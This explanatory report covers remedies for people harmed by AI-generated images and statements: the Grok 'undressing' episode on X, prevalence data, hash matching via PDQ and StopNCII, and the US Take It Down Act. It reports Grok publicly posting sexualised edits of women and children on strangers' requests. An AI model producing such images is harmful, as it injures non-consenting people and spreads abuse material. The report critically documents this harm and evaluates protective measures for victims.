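# Remedies for people harmed by AI outputs they never requested or saw

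## Who is harmed by AI outputs they never asked for, and what could put it right?

People often ask generative AI systems for images, video, speech or text involving real people, and some of the results harm those people. Examples include a nude picture made from a holiday photo, a recording that imitates a relative asking for money, and a paragraph that falsely accuses someone of a crime. Lawmakers, websites, charities and AI companies have responded with takedown rules, shared lists of banned images, labels on AI output, lawsuits and proposals for victims' funds. These measures differ a good deal in whom they help and how quickly.

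An affected person is someone harmed by an AI output about them that they neither requested nor saw being produced. They may have no dealings with the company and often do not know that the output exists. A dissatisfied user, by contrast, has an account, has accepted the company's terms, saw the bad output as soon as it appeared, and can try again, complain or cancel.

KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes court filings in a case brought by four people against xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok. One plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. She learned on 26 February 2026 that he had been arrested on charges involving child sexual abuse material (CSAM, meaning sexual imagery of a minor, real or synthetic). The filings do not present her as a user of X, the social network on which Grok runs. Nobody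 had shared the pictures on X, so she could not have found or reported them there. The other three plaintiffs do use X, though they never asked for the images, and xAI argues that X's terms of service oblige them to sue in Texas. Having an account can therefore count against an affected person even if they did not use it to make anything.

### The kinds of harm, and how many people they reach

Sexual images have drawn the most research. A non-consensual intimate image (NCII) is a real or synthetic sexual or nude image of a person, made or shared without that person's consent. Many of the synthetic ones are deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered images, videos or voice recordings of real people.

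*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports the broadest survey of adults. In mid-2023, they asked 16,693 people in ten countries whether, since turning 18, anyone had digitally altered their face or body to show them nude or in a sexual way without permission. Eight percent said yes (9.4% of men and 6.6% of women). The question covered any digital alteration, however crude, so this is not a count of AI images. An earlier survey by Umbach and others, on deepfakes specifically, found 1.2%. Both figures leave out people who never learned that such images of them existed. Umbach and colleagues suspect this hides more women than men, because men sometimes share such images privately among themselves. Among people who had suffered any of the kinds of image abuse in the survey, women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report damage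 to their mental health.

Some figures on harm to children count children and others count reports, and news coverage often mixes them up. UNICEF, working with INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT, found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of those countries, that was one child in 25. In the UK, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves to a service called Report Remove. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), 420 reports in the first half of 2026 concerned images that the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed 268 of the 2026 cases as illegal material. The figures also include ordinary photo editing, so not all of these images came from AI.

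The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that runs Report Remove with the helpline Childline, identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The charity cautions in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that the number of files doesn't indicate the number of children, because one maker may produce a large set showing the same child.

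The third unit is the report, and here the best-known figure is badly misleading. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child abuse material in the United States, logged 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* attributes 1.1 million of them to Amazon and says that these contained no actionable information. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon had scanned the data it uses to train its models, reported every match with a list of known abuse images, and ticked the reporting form's single box for "Generative AI". None of the 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of the year concerned an AI-generated image, and the company admitted that its loose matching threshold had produced many false alarms.

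Of the remaining reports, about 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed synthetic CSAM, 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it from an uploaded file, and 145,000 concerned users who had put an existing abuse file through an AI tool. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom it calls direct victims of AI-made material in 2024 and 2025, many of them targeted by someone in their lives. That number is far smaller than 1.5 million, but it is the only one of these figures that counts identified people.

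There is less evidence on voice and likeness imitation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a British study in which 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen at least one deepfake, including voice imitations, in the previous six months. That figure doesn't help estimate how many people were imitated. False statements by chatbots are even harder to count, because a wrong answer about a named person appears on one user's screen, leaves no file in circulation, and may change the next time somebody asks.

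### One image, from the model to the search results

A man who wants a nude picture of a colleague might copy a photo from her social media page and upload it to a nudify app, which turns ordinary photos of people into nude or sexual images. The app runs on an image model built by another company. If he posts the result on a forum and a search engine lists the page under her name, five parties have handled the image or the means of making it, and each sees a different part of what happened.

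The developer, the company that built the model, chose the training data and decided which requests the model should refuse. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also see the photo, the request and the result. If it has released the model's files for anyone to download (an open-weight model), it can't see any of these or withdraw the model. The app's operator sees the upload and the customer's account or payment, and can refuse either. Only the man knows for certain who the woman is and that she did not agree.

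The forum is a host, a site that stores and shows other people's content. It receives the finished picture without the request that produced it, so a moderator may be unable to tell whether the picture is real, synthetic or consensual. The forum can delete the post and close the account, but it can't remove copies elsewhere. The search engine has only a page that mentions her name. It can drop the page from its results, but the page stays online. The woman does not know about any of this until somebody tells her.

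Once she knows, she has to approach these parties one at a time. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Americans whose intimate images others had created or shared without consent. One had dealt with Telegram, 4chan, Reddit, Instagram, facial search sites, Google, Bing, pornographic sites, the police, the FBI and a civil court, and the case was still going on.

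*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the older route in four steps: find a tool, obtain a photo, generate the image in private, then distribute it somewhere else. Each step took the maker some effort. Grok on X removed the gap between making the image and posting it, which had given him a chance to stop.

### Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

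Grok has an account on X, and any user can address it by writing "@grok" in a post. In December 2025 xAI let all X users generate and edit images with Grok. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the edited picture in the same thread, where the stranger and everyone else could see it. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. In 97.5% of the replies, someone other than the original poster had called on Grok. That figure covers questions as well as image requests, which made up at least a quarter of the total.

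Requests surged after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days before that post, Grok published 311,762 images. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that it published more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, a total they took from a company that collects posts on X.

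*Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts what one woman's lawyers told a court. She posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had published an altered version showing her in a revealing bikini. More than a hundred people saw the picture over three days. It wasn't labelled as AI-generated, and she feared her employer would think she had taken it herself. She says X refused to remove it when she complained.

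Several groups estimated what share of the outputs was sexual. Their estimates for the peak ranged from 41% to 65%, and a later academic count came to about 3%. The figures differ mostly because the groups chose to count different things.

| Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire, as judged by a Google AI model | 53% |
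| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women, found by two AI models, with some checks by hand | At least 41%, or 1.8 million images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 random images, 29 December to 8 January | Men, women or children in sexual poses, underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65%, or about 3 million images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations, 19 February to 27 March | An explicit request to sexualise a real person, and an image that met it, confirmed by a human reader | About 3% |

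The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images, but the number of people affected is unknown. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted that the group did not look at the original photos or the requests, or try to establish consent. The group's count would therefore have included an image made by someone who asked for a new background behind their own beach photo. Its sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000.

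Fontana and colleagues came closest to measuring consent. In 57 of the 1,526 cases they confirmed, the user wrote as though the picture showed themselves, and in the other 1,469 the user referred to somebody else. This is only a hint about consent, since anyone can write "me" under a stranger's photo. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The researchers also estimated that nearly a quarter of targets were private individuals, but that share is very rough because the AI model that sorted people into celebrities, creators and private individuals was right only 52% of the time when they checked it.

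On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users (AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) dates this to the 9th). The following week it announced that nobody could ask the Grok account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" any longer. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and authorities in France, Britain and California had opened investigations. AI Forensics, the European organisation that published Bouchaud's count, found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. These two figures are comparable, so they are better evidence of a real drop than the 65% and 3% in the table.

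Despite the drop, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits on request, and that its separate app and website still generated sexual content in private. The restrictions also did not affect pictures already posted. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still available on X on 15 January, and even where X had removed a post, the picture still opened at its direct address.

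In the colleague's case the information was scattered among five parties. Here one corporate group held nearly all of it, including the photo, the request, the requester's account, the model and the published result, but the law did not treat the group as one actor. AI Forensics pointed out that the EU's Digital Services Act covers X as a platform while the AI Act covers Grok as a product, and that Grok's own app and website fell outside the Digital Services Act. xAI's terms made users responsible for whatever Grok produced. In January 2026 the organisation concluded that victims "currently have no clear path to remedy".

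### What survivors want, and what a remedy can do

Research on what people want after this kind of abuse mostly covers intimate images in general, including deepfakes. Umbach and colleagues asked people who had reported their experience to the police, a website or an online safety agency why they had done so. The most common reason was to have the images taken down (36.3%), followed by having the perpetrator punished (32.5%), bringing the perpetrator before the law (27.3%), getting emotional support (27.0%), identifying the perpetrator (24.3%), getting information about their options (23.5%) and having what happened recognised (20.1%). The survey did not list money as a reason, so we can't tell from it how many wanted money, but SVPA's *Online sexual exploitation and abuse in the United States* (2026), a report built on survivors' accounts, includes financial loss among the effects of such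 abuse.

The people Qiwei and colleagues interviewed had similar goals. Some wanted the content gone, while others reported it to leave a record or to make the perpetrator stop. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common each goal is. One participant no longer had the stolen photos and could report them only by finding them again on the abusive site and taking screenshots. The participant had to do this five more times because reports failed or somebody uploaded the photos again.

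From this research and from the cases above, six things emerge that a remedy might do for an affected person:

- Stop the spread. Hosts remove the copies they hold and block new uploads of the same image.
- Erase. The image, or the personal data behind it, disappears from the places that keep it, including search results and, where possible, the AI model itself.
- Establish the truth. The affected person can show an employer, a school or a court that the image is fake or the statement false.
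- Identify the maker. Somebody connects the output to the account and the person that requested it.
- Pay. Money reaches the affected person from the maker, a fund or a company.
- Prevent repetition. The same maker, or the same system, cannot do it again.

The aims can conflict. Another interview participant deleted abusive messages on the chat platform Discord because she could not bear to look at them, then learned that Discord needed them as evidence before it would act on her report. A host that quickly deletes an image may also delete the evidence needed to trace its maker.

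Some of the abuse in the Grok episode may be fairly easy to prevent from happening again, despite the episode's size. Among the cases Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 170 repeat users, a fifth of those involved, accounted for 56% of the images, and nine people accounted for a fifth of the images. Closing a few accounts would have removed a good deal of the abuse. The remaining 44% came from 669 people with one confirmed case each, and only a change to the system would have stopped them.

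Most of the other aims depend on the affected person coming forward. In the ten-country survey, which could count only people who knew they were victims, 30.9% of victims had told nobody. UN Women's *When justice fails* (2026) gives some of the reasons. Victims who report must show the images to police officers, lawyers and moderators, their names go on official records, and the abuser may sue them for defamation.

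## How does hash matching stop a reported image from spreading?

A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself online can ask several large platforms to block it without sending them the picture. Her own phone or computer turns the image into a short code, called a hash, and the platforms compare it with the codes of pictures people upload. This works well for finding copies of a reported picture, but much less well for stopping new pictures of the same woman, which AI tools can make in seconds.

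### Exact and perceptual hashes

Press accounts often confuse two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, identifies a file exactly. Identical files always give the same code, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, about half of the code's 256 ones and zeros flip. Platforms routinely shrink and recompress pictures, so a copy that has passed through a messaging app looks the same to a person but no longer matches the original's code.

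A perceptual hash is a code based on how a picture looks, so a resized or recompressed copy gets nearly the same code as the original. The software measures how far apart two codes are instead of checking whether they are equal. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* describes a range of methods, from exact hashes, through perceptual ones such as PhotoDNA and PDQ, to machine-learning systems that compare what pictures show. Methods further along this range recognise more altered copies but need more computing power.

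STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* described the hash behind StopNCII.org, a reporting service for adults, as "a unique fingerprint". The service's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, states that duplicates "all have the exact same hash value". Both descriptions fit a cryptographic hash better than a perceptual one, so anyone who took them literally would conclude that altering one pixel gets a picture past the check. The difference between the two kinds of hash also matters in law, because American platforms have been required since May 2026 to look for identical copies of a reported picture.

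### How PDQ compares two pictures

PDQ is a perceptual hash that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes for anyone to use. The documentation for one version of the software, on pkg.go.dev, lists the steps:

1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. It converts the colours to shades of grey.
3. It smooths the result and reduces it to 64 by 64 points.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, a calculation that describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark down to fine ripples. It keeps a 16 by 16 block of numbers giving the strengths of the 256 broadest patterns and discards the rest.
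5. It finds the median of those 256 numbers, then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

PDQ turns a picture into a 256-bit code, written as 64 characters. Resizing and recompression mostly alter fine detail, which PDQ discards, so the code hardly changes. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their codes differ, a number called the Hamming distance. PDQ's designers recommend treating two pictures as a match if their codes differ in 31 bits or fewer, about 12% of the total.

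The first code in the example below comes from the documentation of another version on pkg.go.dev. The other two codes and the distances are invented.

| Picture | First four characters | The same characters as bits | Bits that differ from the original, out of 256 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | e77b | 1110 0111 0111 1011 | | |
| Smaller, recompressed copy | e76b | 1110 0111 0110 1011 | 8 | Match |
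| Unrelated picture | b25c | 1011 0010 0101 1100 | 124 | No match |

The copy differs from the original in one of the 16 bits shown, and the unrelated picture differs in eight. Unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of the 256 bits, because each bit has an even chance of agreeing. If the bits behaved like independent coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would differ in 31 or fewer bits less than once in 10^36 comparisons. Real pictures are less random. Two photos with the same plain background share much of their broad layout, so their codes can be close. PDQ therefore also gives each picture a quality score, which is low when the picture has little detail, and a platform can ignore codes with low scores.

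Matching has to allow for small differences between codes even when a picture hasn't been altered. The developers of the Go version warn that their program and Meta's original may produce slightly different codes for the same file, because the two programs resize pictures differently.

Matching takes little storage. Each code is 32 bytes, so a list of two million fits into 64 megabytes, less than many phone apps. But the method works only if the list includes codes for the right pictures and platforms check it.

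### One case on StopNCII.org

SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, and its Revenge Porn Helpline run StopNCII, which Meta helped set up in 2021. Suppose a friend has sent the woman whose colleague put her photo through a nudify app a copy of the result. The StopNCII site asks her whether she is the person in the picture, whether she is over 18 now and was when it was taken, whether she still has the file, and whether it shows her nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act. She selects the file, and her device computes its hash. The picture stays on her device, and StopNCII passes only the hash to participating companies.

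According to SWGfL, when somebody uploads a picture that matches the code, a participating platform sends it for moderation if it meets the platform's own policy requirements. If the moderators find that it breaks the rules, the platform can remove it and block it from spreading further. She doesn't have to search for each copy, and nobody looks at the picture unless somebody else tries to post it.

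Because the picture never leaves the user's device, nobody at StopNCII can check what it shows. Someone could submit the hash of a news photograph or an embarrassing but ordinary picture of a politician. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, calls hashes that nobody has checked "unverified". In its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), Ofcom advises platforms to have people review more of the matches when they rely on unverified hashes, or when they set their software to catch as many copies as possible. Platforms can review fewer if another tool confirms that the picture is intimate. Ofcom also asks them to weigh the delay from a review against the harm a mistake could do to the uploader, who might lose an account or income.

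Registering a hash does not guarantee removal, because moderators apply their own platform's rules, which may not cover some images that harm people. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* mentions 39 reports about images that were intimate in the person's own culture, such as a woman without the hijab she usually wears, but did not meet the British legal definition.

The requirement to have the file also excludes people like the survivor in Qiwei and colleagues' study who no longer had the stolen photos. A person shown in a deepfake normally never had the file, so she can register it only after finding it and saving a copy.

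By November 2025, people were using StopNCII to protect two million images, 97% more than a year earlier, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The service had handled more than 785,000 cases, averaging about two and a half images each. These figures count the images and cases people registered and don't measure how often platforms blocked an upload. The removal rate of over 90% on StopNCII's home page is for the Helpline, whose staff report images to websites. In 2025, 98.9% of the images they reported were of women.

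The regulator Ofcom concluded in its *Statement* (2026), based on the available evidence, that hash matching is effective at detecting intimate images shared without consent. It set StopNCII as the benchmark, so platforms should use a database at least as good.

### Pictures of people under 18

NCMEC's Take It Down service, which opened in early 2023, works much like StopNCII for pictures of people who were under 18 when the picture was made, including those who are now adults. The person's device computes the hash, the picture stays on the device, and the person doesn't have to give a name. The service is separate from the US Take It Down Act of 2025, despite the shared name.

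Britain's Report Remove instead has the child send the picture or a link to the IWF, whose analysts look at it and decide whether it is illegal. If it is, they hash it and ask websites to take down any copies, while Childline offers the child counselling. The IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026) records 1,894 reports from children in 2025, 66% more than in 2024. Analysts confirmed abuse imagery in 1,175 of them. These reports led to 2,963 images and 509 videos being hashed or removed.

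About a third of the confirmed reports involved sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a picture unless the child pays or sends more. Blocking is especially valuable in these cases because the IWF can hash the picture before the blackmailer posts it. However, blocking cannot stop the blackmailer from sending the picture to the child's friends in a private message. By October 2026, the year's sextortion reports had already passed the 2025 total, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

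An adult who uses StopNCII keeps the picture private, so the platforms receive an unverified hash. Report Remove gives them a hash they can trust, but the child has to let an analyst see the picture. The IWF has people grade every image, including those it finds itself. Its list had 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, 317,101 of them added that year, and 54 member organisations subscribed to it. The IWF explains that the list also includes AI-generated images realistic enough to pass for photographs, because British law treats them in the same way as photographs.

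Video hashes are harder to share between lists than image hashes. One of Meta's methods turns a whole video into a 256-kilobyte signature, and another matches videos by counting the frames that look alike. Software can't convert a hash from one company's format to another's, so it has to hash the video again. The Tech Coalition, an industry group of 60 companies against online child abuse, has spent four years on this problem. Its *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes how NCMEC and Thorn, a child-protection charity that builds software, rehashed more than 220,000 known abuse videos into the formats that Google and Meta use. The project has now covered more than 784,000 videos, 435,000 of them in 2025.

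NCMEC could do this because it holds the videos. StopNCII does not hold its users' pictures, so if platforms moved to a new kind of hash, it would have to ask people to register their files again. The problem has already come up in a small way. StopNCII added Microsoft's PhotoDNA in March 2024, as UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII Announces PhotoDNA Integration and Niantic as New Industry Partner* (2024) reported, and PhotoDNA codes cannot be compared with PDQ codes.

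### Platforms that do not check

By March 2024 StopNCII's partners included Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, Bumble, OnlyFans and Aylo, the company behind Pornhub. Bluesky joined in November 2025. Google announced only in September 2025 that it planned to work with StopNCII, and advocates called this overdue, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). SWGfL has since listed Meta, TikTok and Microsoft as users of its hashes, and said Google has signalled that it intends to use them. Search matters for a person whose picture is on an obscure site because most people would never find that site without a search engine.

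The sites most likely to host such pictures have the least reason to volunteer for hash matching. Mortimer reports that 26.8% of the places where the Helpline's clients found their images in 2025 were general pornography sites. In Britain, taking part is no longer entirely voluntary. Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom has expected services at particular risk to match uploads against a list of intimate images or use an equally effective method. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that the regulator contacted 25 high-risk services, of which several were adding StopNCII and several others had blocked visitors from Britain. In late October, Ofcom opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, which it did not name.

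A site can comply by blocking British visitors, but this does little for the person in the picture. People abroad can still see it, and so can people in Britain with some effort.

Ofcom's new rule also leaves the affected person to start the process. Survivors told STV News that they still had to search the internet for pictures of themselves. An Ofcom official replied that a person would now need to report an image only once. That is accurate for a single picture on platforms that use the list, and it is an improvement, but it doesn't help a person who hasn't found the picture yet.

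Others could add hashes on her behalf. The UK Safer Internet Centre reported that SWGfL has called for platforms to share hashes through StopNCII. Other platforms could then block a picture that Instagram had taken down, even if the woman in it never opened a case. Mortimer writes that Britain's new Crime and Policing Act requires such images to be hashed and the hashes to be shared across the industry. But if one platform wrongly removed a picture and shared its hash, the others might block it too.

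Hash matching can't check pictures sent through messaging services that use end-to-end encryption. Only the sender and recipient can read these messages, so the company can't see a picture to compute its hash. Some messaging services use this encryption, and private messages, including email, texts and direct messages, accounted for 19.6% of the places where the Helpline's clients found their images. IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* argues for checking pictures on the sender's phone before the app encrypts them.

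Opponents of such scanning worry about who controls the list. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) examines how somebody could add other pictures to it, so that phones report when people who have done nothing illegal photograph a particular place. In tests of PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash, matching loosely enough to catch altered copies generally made this spying easier too. That much loss of privacy is especially difficult to justify for StopNCII's list, since nobody has checked the images behind its hashes.

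### How often does matching go wrong?

Public measurements are fairly scarce, and they mostly concern deliberate attempts to defeat the software. McKeown and Buchanan, in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), complained about this gap and tested PDQ, NeuralHash and an older method, pHash, on a million images, each in seven altered versions. Earlier work they reviewed had found that pHash had trouble with patterned pictures, and that another method, Blockhash, had trouble with plain backgrounds and smooth gradients.

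If a platform raises the threshold above 31 bits, it catches more heavily altered copies but also flags more harmless pictures. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye estimated the effect on WhatsApp, assuming that people send 4.5 billion images a day, that one in ten million is illegal, and that the list holds 100,000 hashes.

| PDQ threshold | Harmless images flagged each day |
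|---|---|
| 70 bits | about 1 million |
| 85 bits | about 130 million |
| 90 bits | about 1.6 billion |

On their assumptions, only about 450 illegal images pass through the app each day. Even a 70-bit threshold would produce more than 2,000 false alarms for each illegal image, and a 90-bit threshold would flag over a third of everything people sent. The surveillance study found a similar problem with other pictures, with PDQ wrongly flagging 1% of harmless images at a threshold of about 83 bits.

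These thresholds are far looser than the 31 bits that PDQ's designers recommend, and the numbers would be much lower at that setting. But they show why a platform can't keep raising the threshold until nothing gets through. As long as false matches are rare, their number also grows roughly in proportion to the number of hashes on the list. StopNCII's list is 20 times as long as the one Jain and colleagues assumed, so a platform should expect about 20 times as many false matches at any given threshold.

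Amazon's scan of its AI training data, with its many false alarms, has already shown what loose matching can do outside the laboratory.

Researchers disagree about how easily a determined person could get a known picture past the check. McKeown and Buchanan's review describes attacks on PDQ and similar methods that changed pictures' hashes so much that a threshold loose enough to catch them would have produced an unacceptable number of false matches. By contrast, *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash fairly robust, and attributed this partly to random variation in the hashes themselves. It also found that the three methods held up well against attempts to reconstruct a picture from its hash, a worry for anyone who has sent StopNCII the hash of a nude photo.

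This dispute matters less for a private individual than for a police force pursuing organised offenders. Somebody who forwards a colleague's fake nude to a group of friends usually has no reason to alter it, and probably doesn't know that a list exists. Forwarding mainly resizes and compresses the picture, and perceptual hashes handle those changes best. An ex-partner determined to keep a picture online is a harder case, because they may alter it to avoid a match.

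### New pictures of the same person

A PDQ code records the broad layout of light and dark in one picture. If the man in the earlier example runs the app again and gets an image of his colleague in a different pose or room, the layout changes. The new code will probably differ from the old one in about 128 bits, as it would for a picture of a stranger. A threshold high enough to catch the new image would also flag a large share of all the pictures on the platform.

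Hash matching can remove most of the work for a person targeted by one picture that hundreds of people repost. But a harasser can generate a new picture in a few seconds, and each time the person targeted has to learn that it exists, find it, save it and register it.

The clearest example is from the winter of 2025 to 2026, when Grok posted edited pictures of women under their own photos. Bouchaud notes that X's own risk assessment described its hash-matching system as integrated with StopNCII, so X already had the tool that regulators were recommending. But the pictures were new, so their hashes could not have been on any list. Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, whereas StopNCII had needed four years to collect two million hashes.

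StopNCII does not accept ordinary photos, so the woman cannot submit the original in place of the fake. The two might have similar codes, since a nudify app may change the clothing and leave the pose and background almost as they were. But a list of ordinary photos would block the woman's own holiday pictures along with the fakes, and anyone could use it to suppress a photograph they disliked.

People can't register a picture they don't know about. The Helpline had 4,390 direct contacts in 2025, and only 63 reports of somebody sharing synthetic sexual images. Mortimer thinks the true number is much higher. She writes that people who make these images often want approval from others who do the same, and that the victims are often unaware.

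Child-protection organisations face the same difficulty, even though their analysts search for material. The IWF announced in October 2026 that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of that year than in all of 2025. Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* states that hashing can often identify known abuse material, but that unseen material is harder to detect, particularly when AI has generated it. Of the 57 members that answered the group's survey, 37 used PhotoDNA.

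A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to estimate what a picture shows, such as whether it contains nudity. It can flag a fake that is on no list the first time somebody posts it, but it can't tell who the person in the picture is or whether they agreed to it. This may not matter on a social network that bans all nudity, because the platform would remove the picture anyway. On a pornography site, almost every upload contains nudity, so a nudity classifier can't help find the one that the woman did not consent to.

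A classifier that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless pictures would flag 45 million of them a day on a service as large as the one in Jain and colleagues' estimate. Classifiers seem more useful as a second check on pictures that have already matched a hash. If the software confirms that a match is an intimate image, as Ofcom's draft guidance allows, fewer moderators need to look at it.

Watermarks are another way to recognise new pictures, if the developer has hidden them in the tool's output. They identify the software that made a picture, not the person it depicts.

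Face matching comes closest to what the woman needs. Software converts measurements of a face into a string of numbers, called a template, that changes little with pose, lighting or background. A platform with her template could look for new sexual pictures showing her face, including ones nobody had reported. It could also use a classifier to tell her only about matches that contained nudity.

To match faces, the platform would need to store a template of the face of everyone who asked for protection, which reveals far more than a hash of one picture. It would also need to measure the faces in other people's uploads, almost all of which have nothing to do with abuse. European data protection law places special restrictions on using biometric data to identify people. Lookalikes would cause false alarms, and the system would also flag nude pictures that a woman posts of herself by choice.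 The operator could use the same system to find any face it added, even if that person had never asked for protection. A stalker who managed to enrol somebody else's face could use the alerts to follow that person across the platform.

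## Do laws that make platforms remove images work?

Hash matching depends mostly on platforms that choose to take part or that a regulator like Ofcom can press to do so. Since May 2026, the United States has let a person shown in an intimate picture demand that a platform take it down within 48 hours, whether or not the platform uses a shared list of hashes.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

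Federal law used to give American platforms little reason to delete an intimate picture of an adult. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online services from most liability for content that other people provide. State laws mostly punish the person who shared the picture and don't make the platform remove it. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes publishing such images without consent a federal crime, and its Section 3 creates a notice-and-removal process. Platforms had a year to prepare.

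The Act's "covered platforms" are websites, apps and online services that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for content that users create, including messages, videos, images, games and audio files. The term also covers those that serve the public and regularly publish, curate, host or make available non-consensual intimate images as part of their business, as "revenge porn" sites do. The Act excludes broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly show material the owner has chosen, such as a news site with readers' comments.

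A valid request must be in writing and contain four things:

- a physical or electronic signature, either from the person shown or from somebody she has authorised;
- enough information for the platform to find the picture;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, with any information that would help the platform judge this;
- her contact details, or those of the person acting for her.

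Under the US Take It Down Act, a victim can ask a platform to remove an image without having the file, which StopNCII requires, or knowing who made it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces Section 3 of the Act, tells businesses that the Act also protects people who have no account with them.

Once the platform receives a valid request, it must remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". Congress did not define the important words in that phrase. On the narrowest reading, an identical copy is the same file, so a platform could search with a cryptographic hash and miss every resized version. The FTC advises platforms to consider hashing to keep removed pictures from coming back, and to consider sharing the hashes with StopNCII or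 NCMEC, but it doesn't require either.

The law also covers only intimate pictures, meaning those that show nudity or sexual conduct. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that bikini and lingerie pictures technically fall outside this definition. Much of what Grok posted in January 2026 would therefore not have been covered.

A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If the FTC treated each ignored request as one violation, 100 ignored requests could cost a platform about $5.3 million. Section 3 does not give the person in the picture a right to sue the platform, so she depends on the FTC to act. It does protect a platform that removes a picture in good faith, when the circumstances make it apparent that someone published it unlawfully, even if the picture later proves lawful. This protection does not cover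 a platform's good-faith decision to leave a picture up.

### Does the Act reach nudify apps?

A nudify app that returns a fake nude only to the customer who supplied the photo does not provide a forum, so it fails the first test. It might meet the second, because giving the customer the image could count as making it available. But the removal process applies to pictures "published on the covered platform", and a picture that only one customer can see is hard to describe as published. The woman whose colleague made a fake of her could send a removal request to the forum where he posted it. She could hardly send one to the app, because she would have to tell its operator where to find a picture in an account she can't see.

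On 20 May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites. It published the letter (2026) without the recipients' names. The file name refers to nudify sites, but the word doesn't appear in the text. FTC staff wrote that they had reason to believe each site was a covered platform and gave people no way to request the removal of images "appearing on the platform". They quoted both tests for a covered platform without saying which one the site met, and added that the letter was not a formal determination.

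The letters show that the FTC is willing to treat some of these sites as covered. They don't settle whether an app that shows its output only to the customer is covered. A site with a public gallery of fakes would be covered much more easily, and the public can't tell whether the recipients had such galleries.

David Louk, a deputy city attorney in San Francisco, explains in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (Louk, 2026) that the law generally separates tools that generate images from platforms that host them, and that Grok is a rare case that combines the two. The Act covers images Grok posts in public threads on X if they are explicit enough, but it is much less clear whether it covers images Grok's separate app returns in private.

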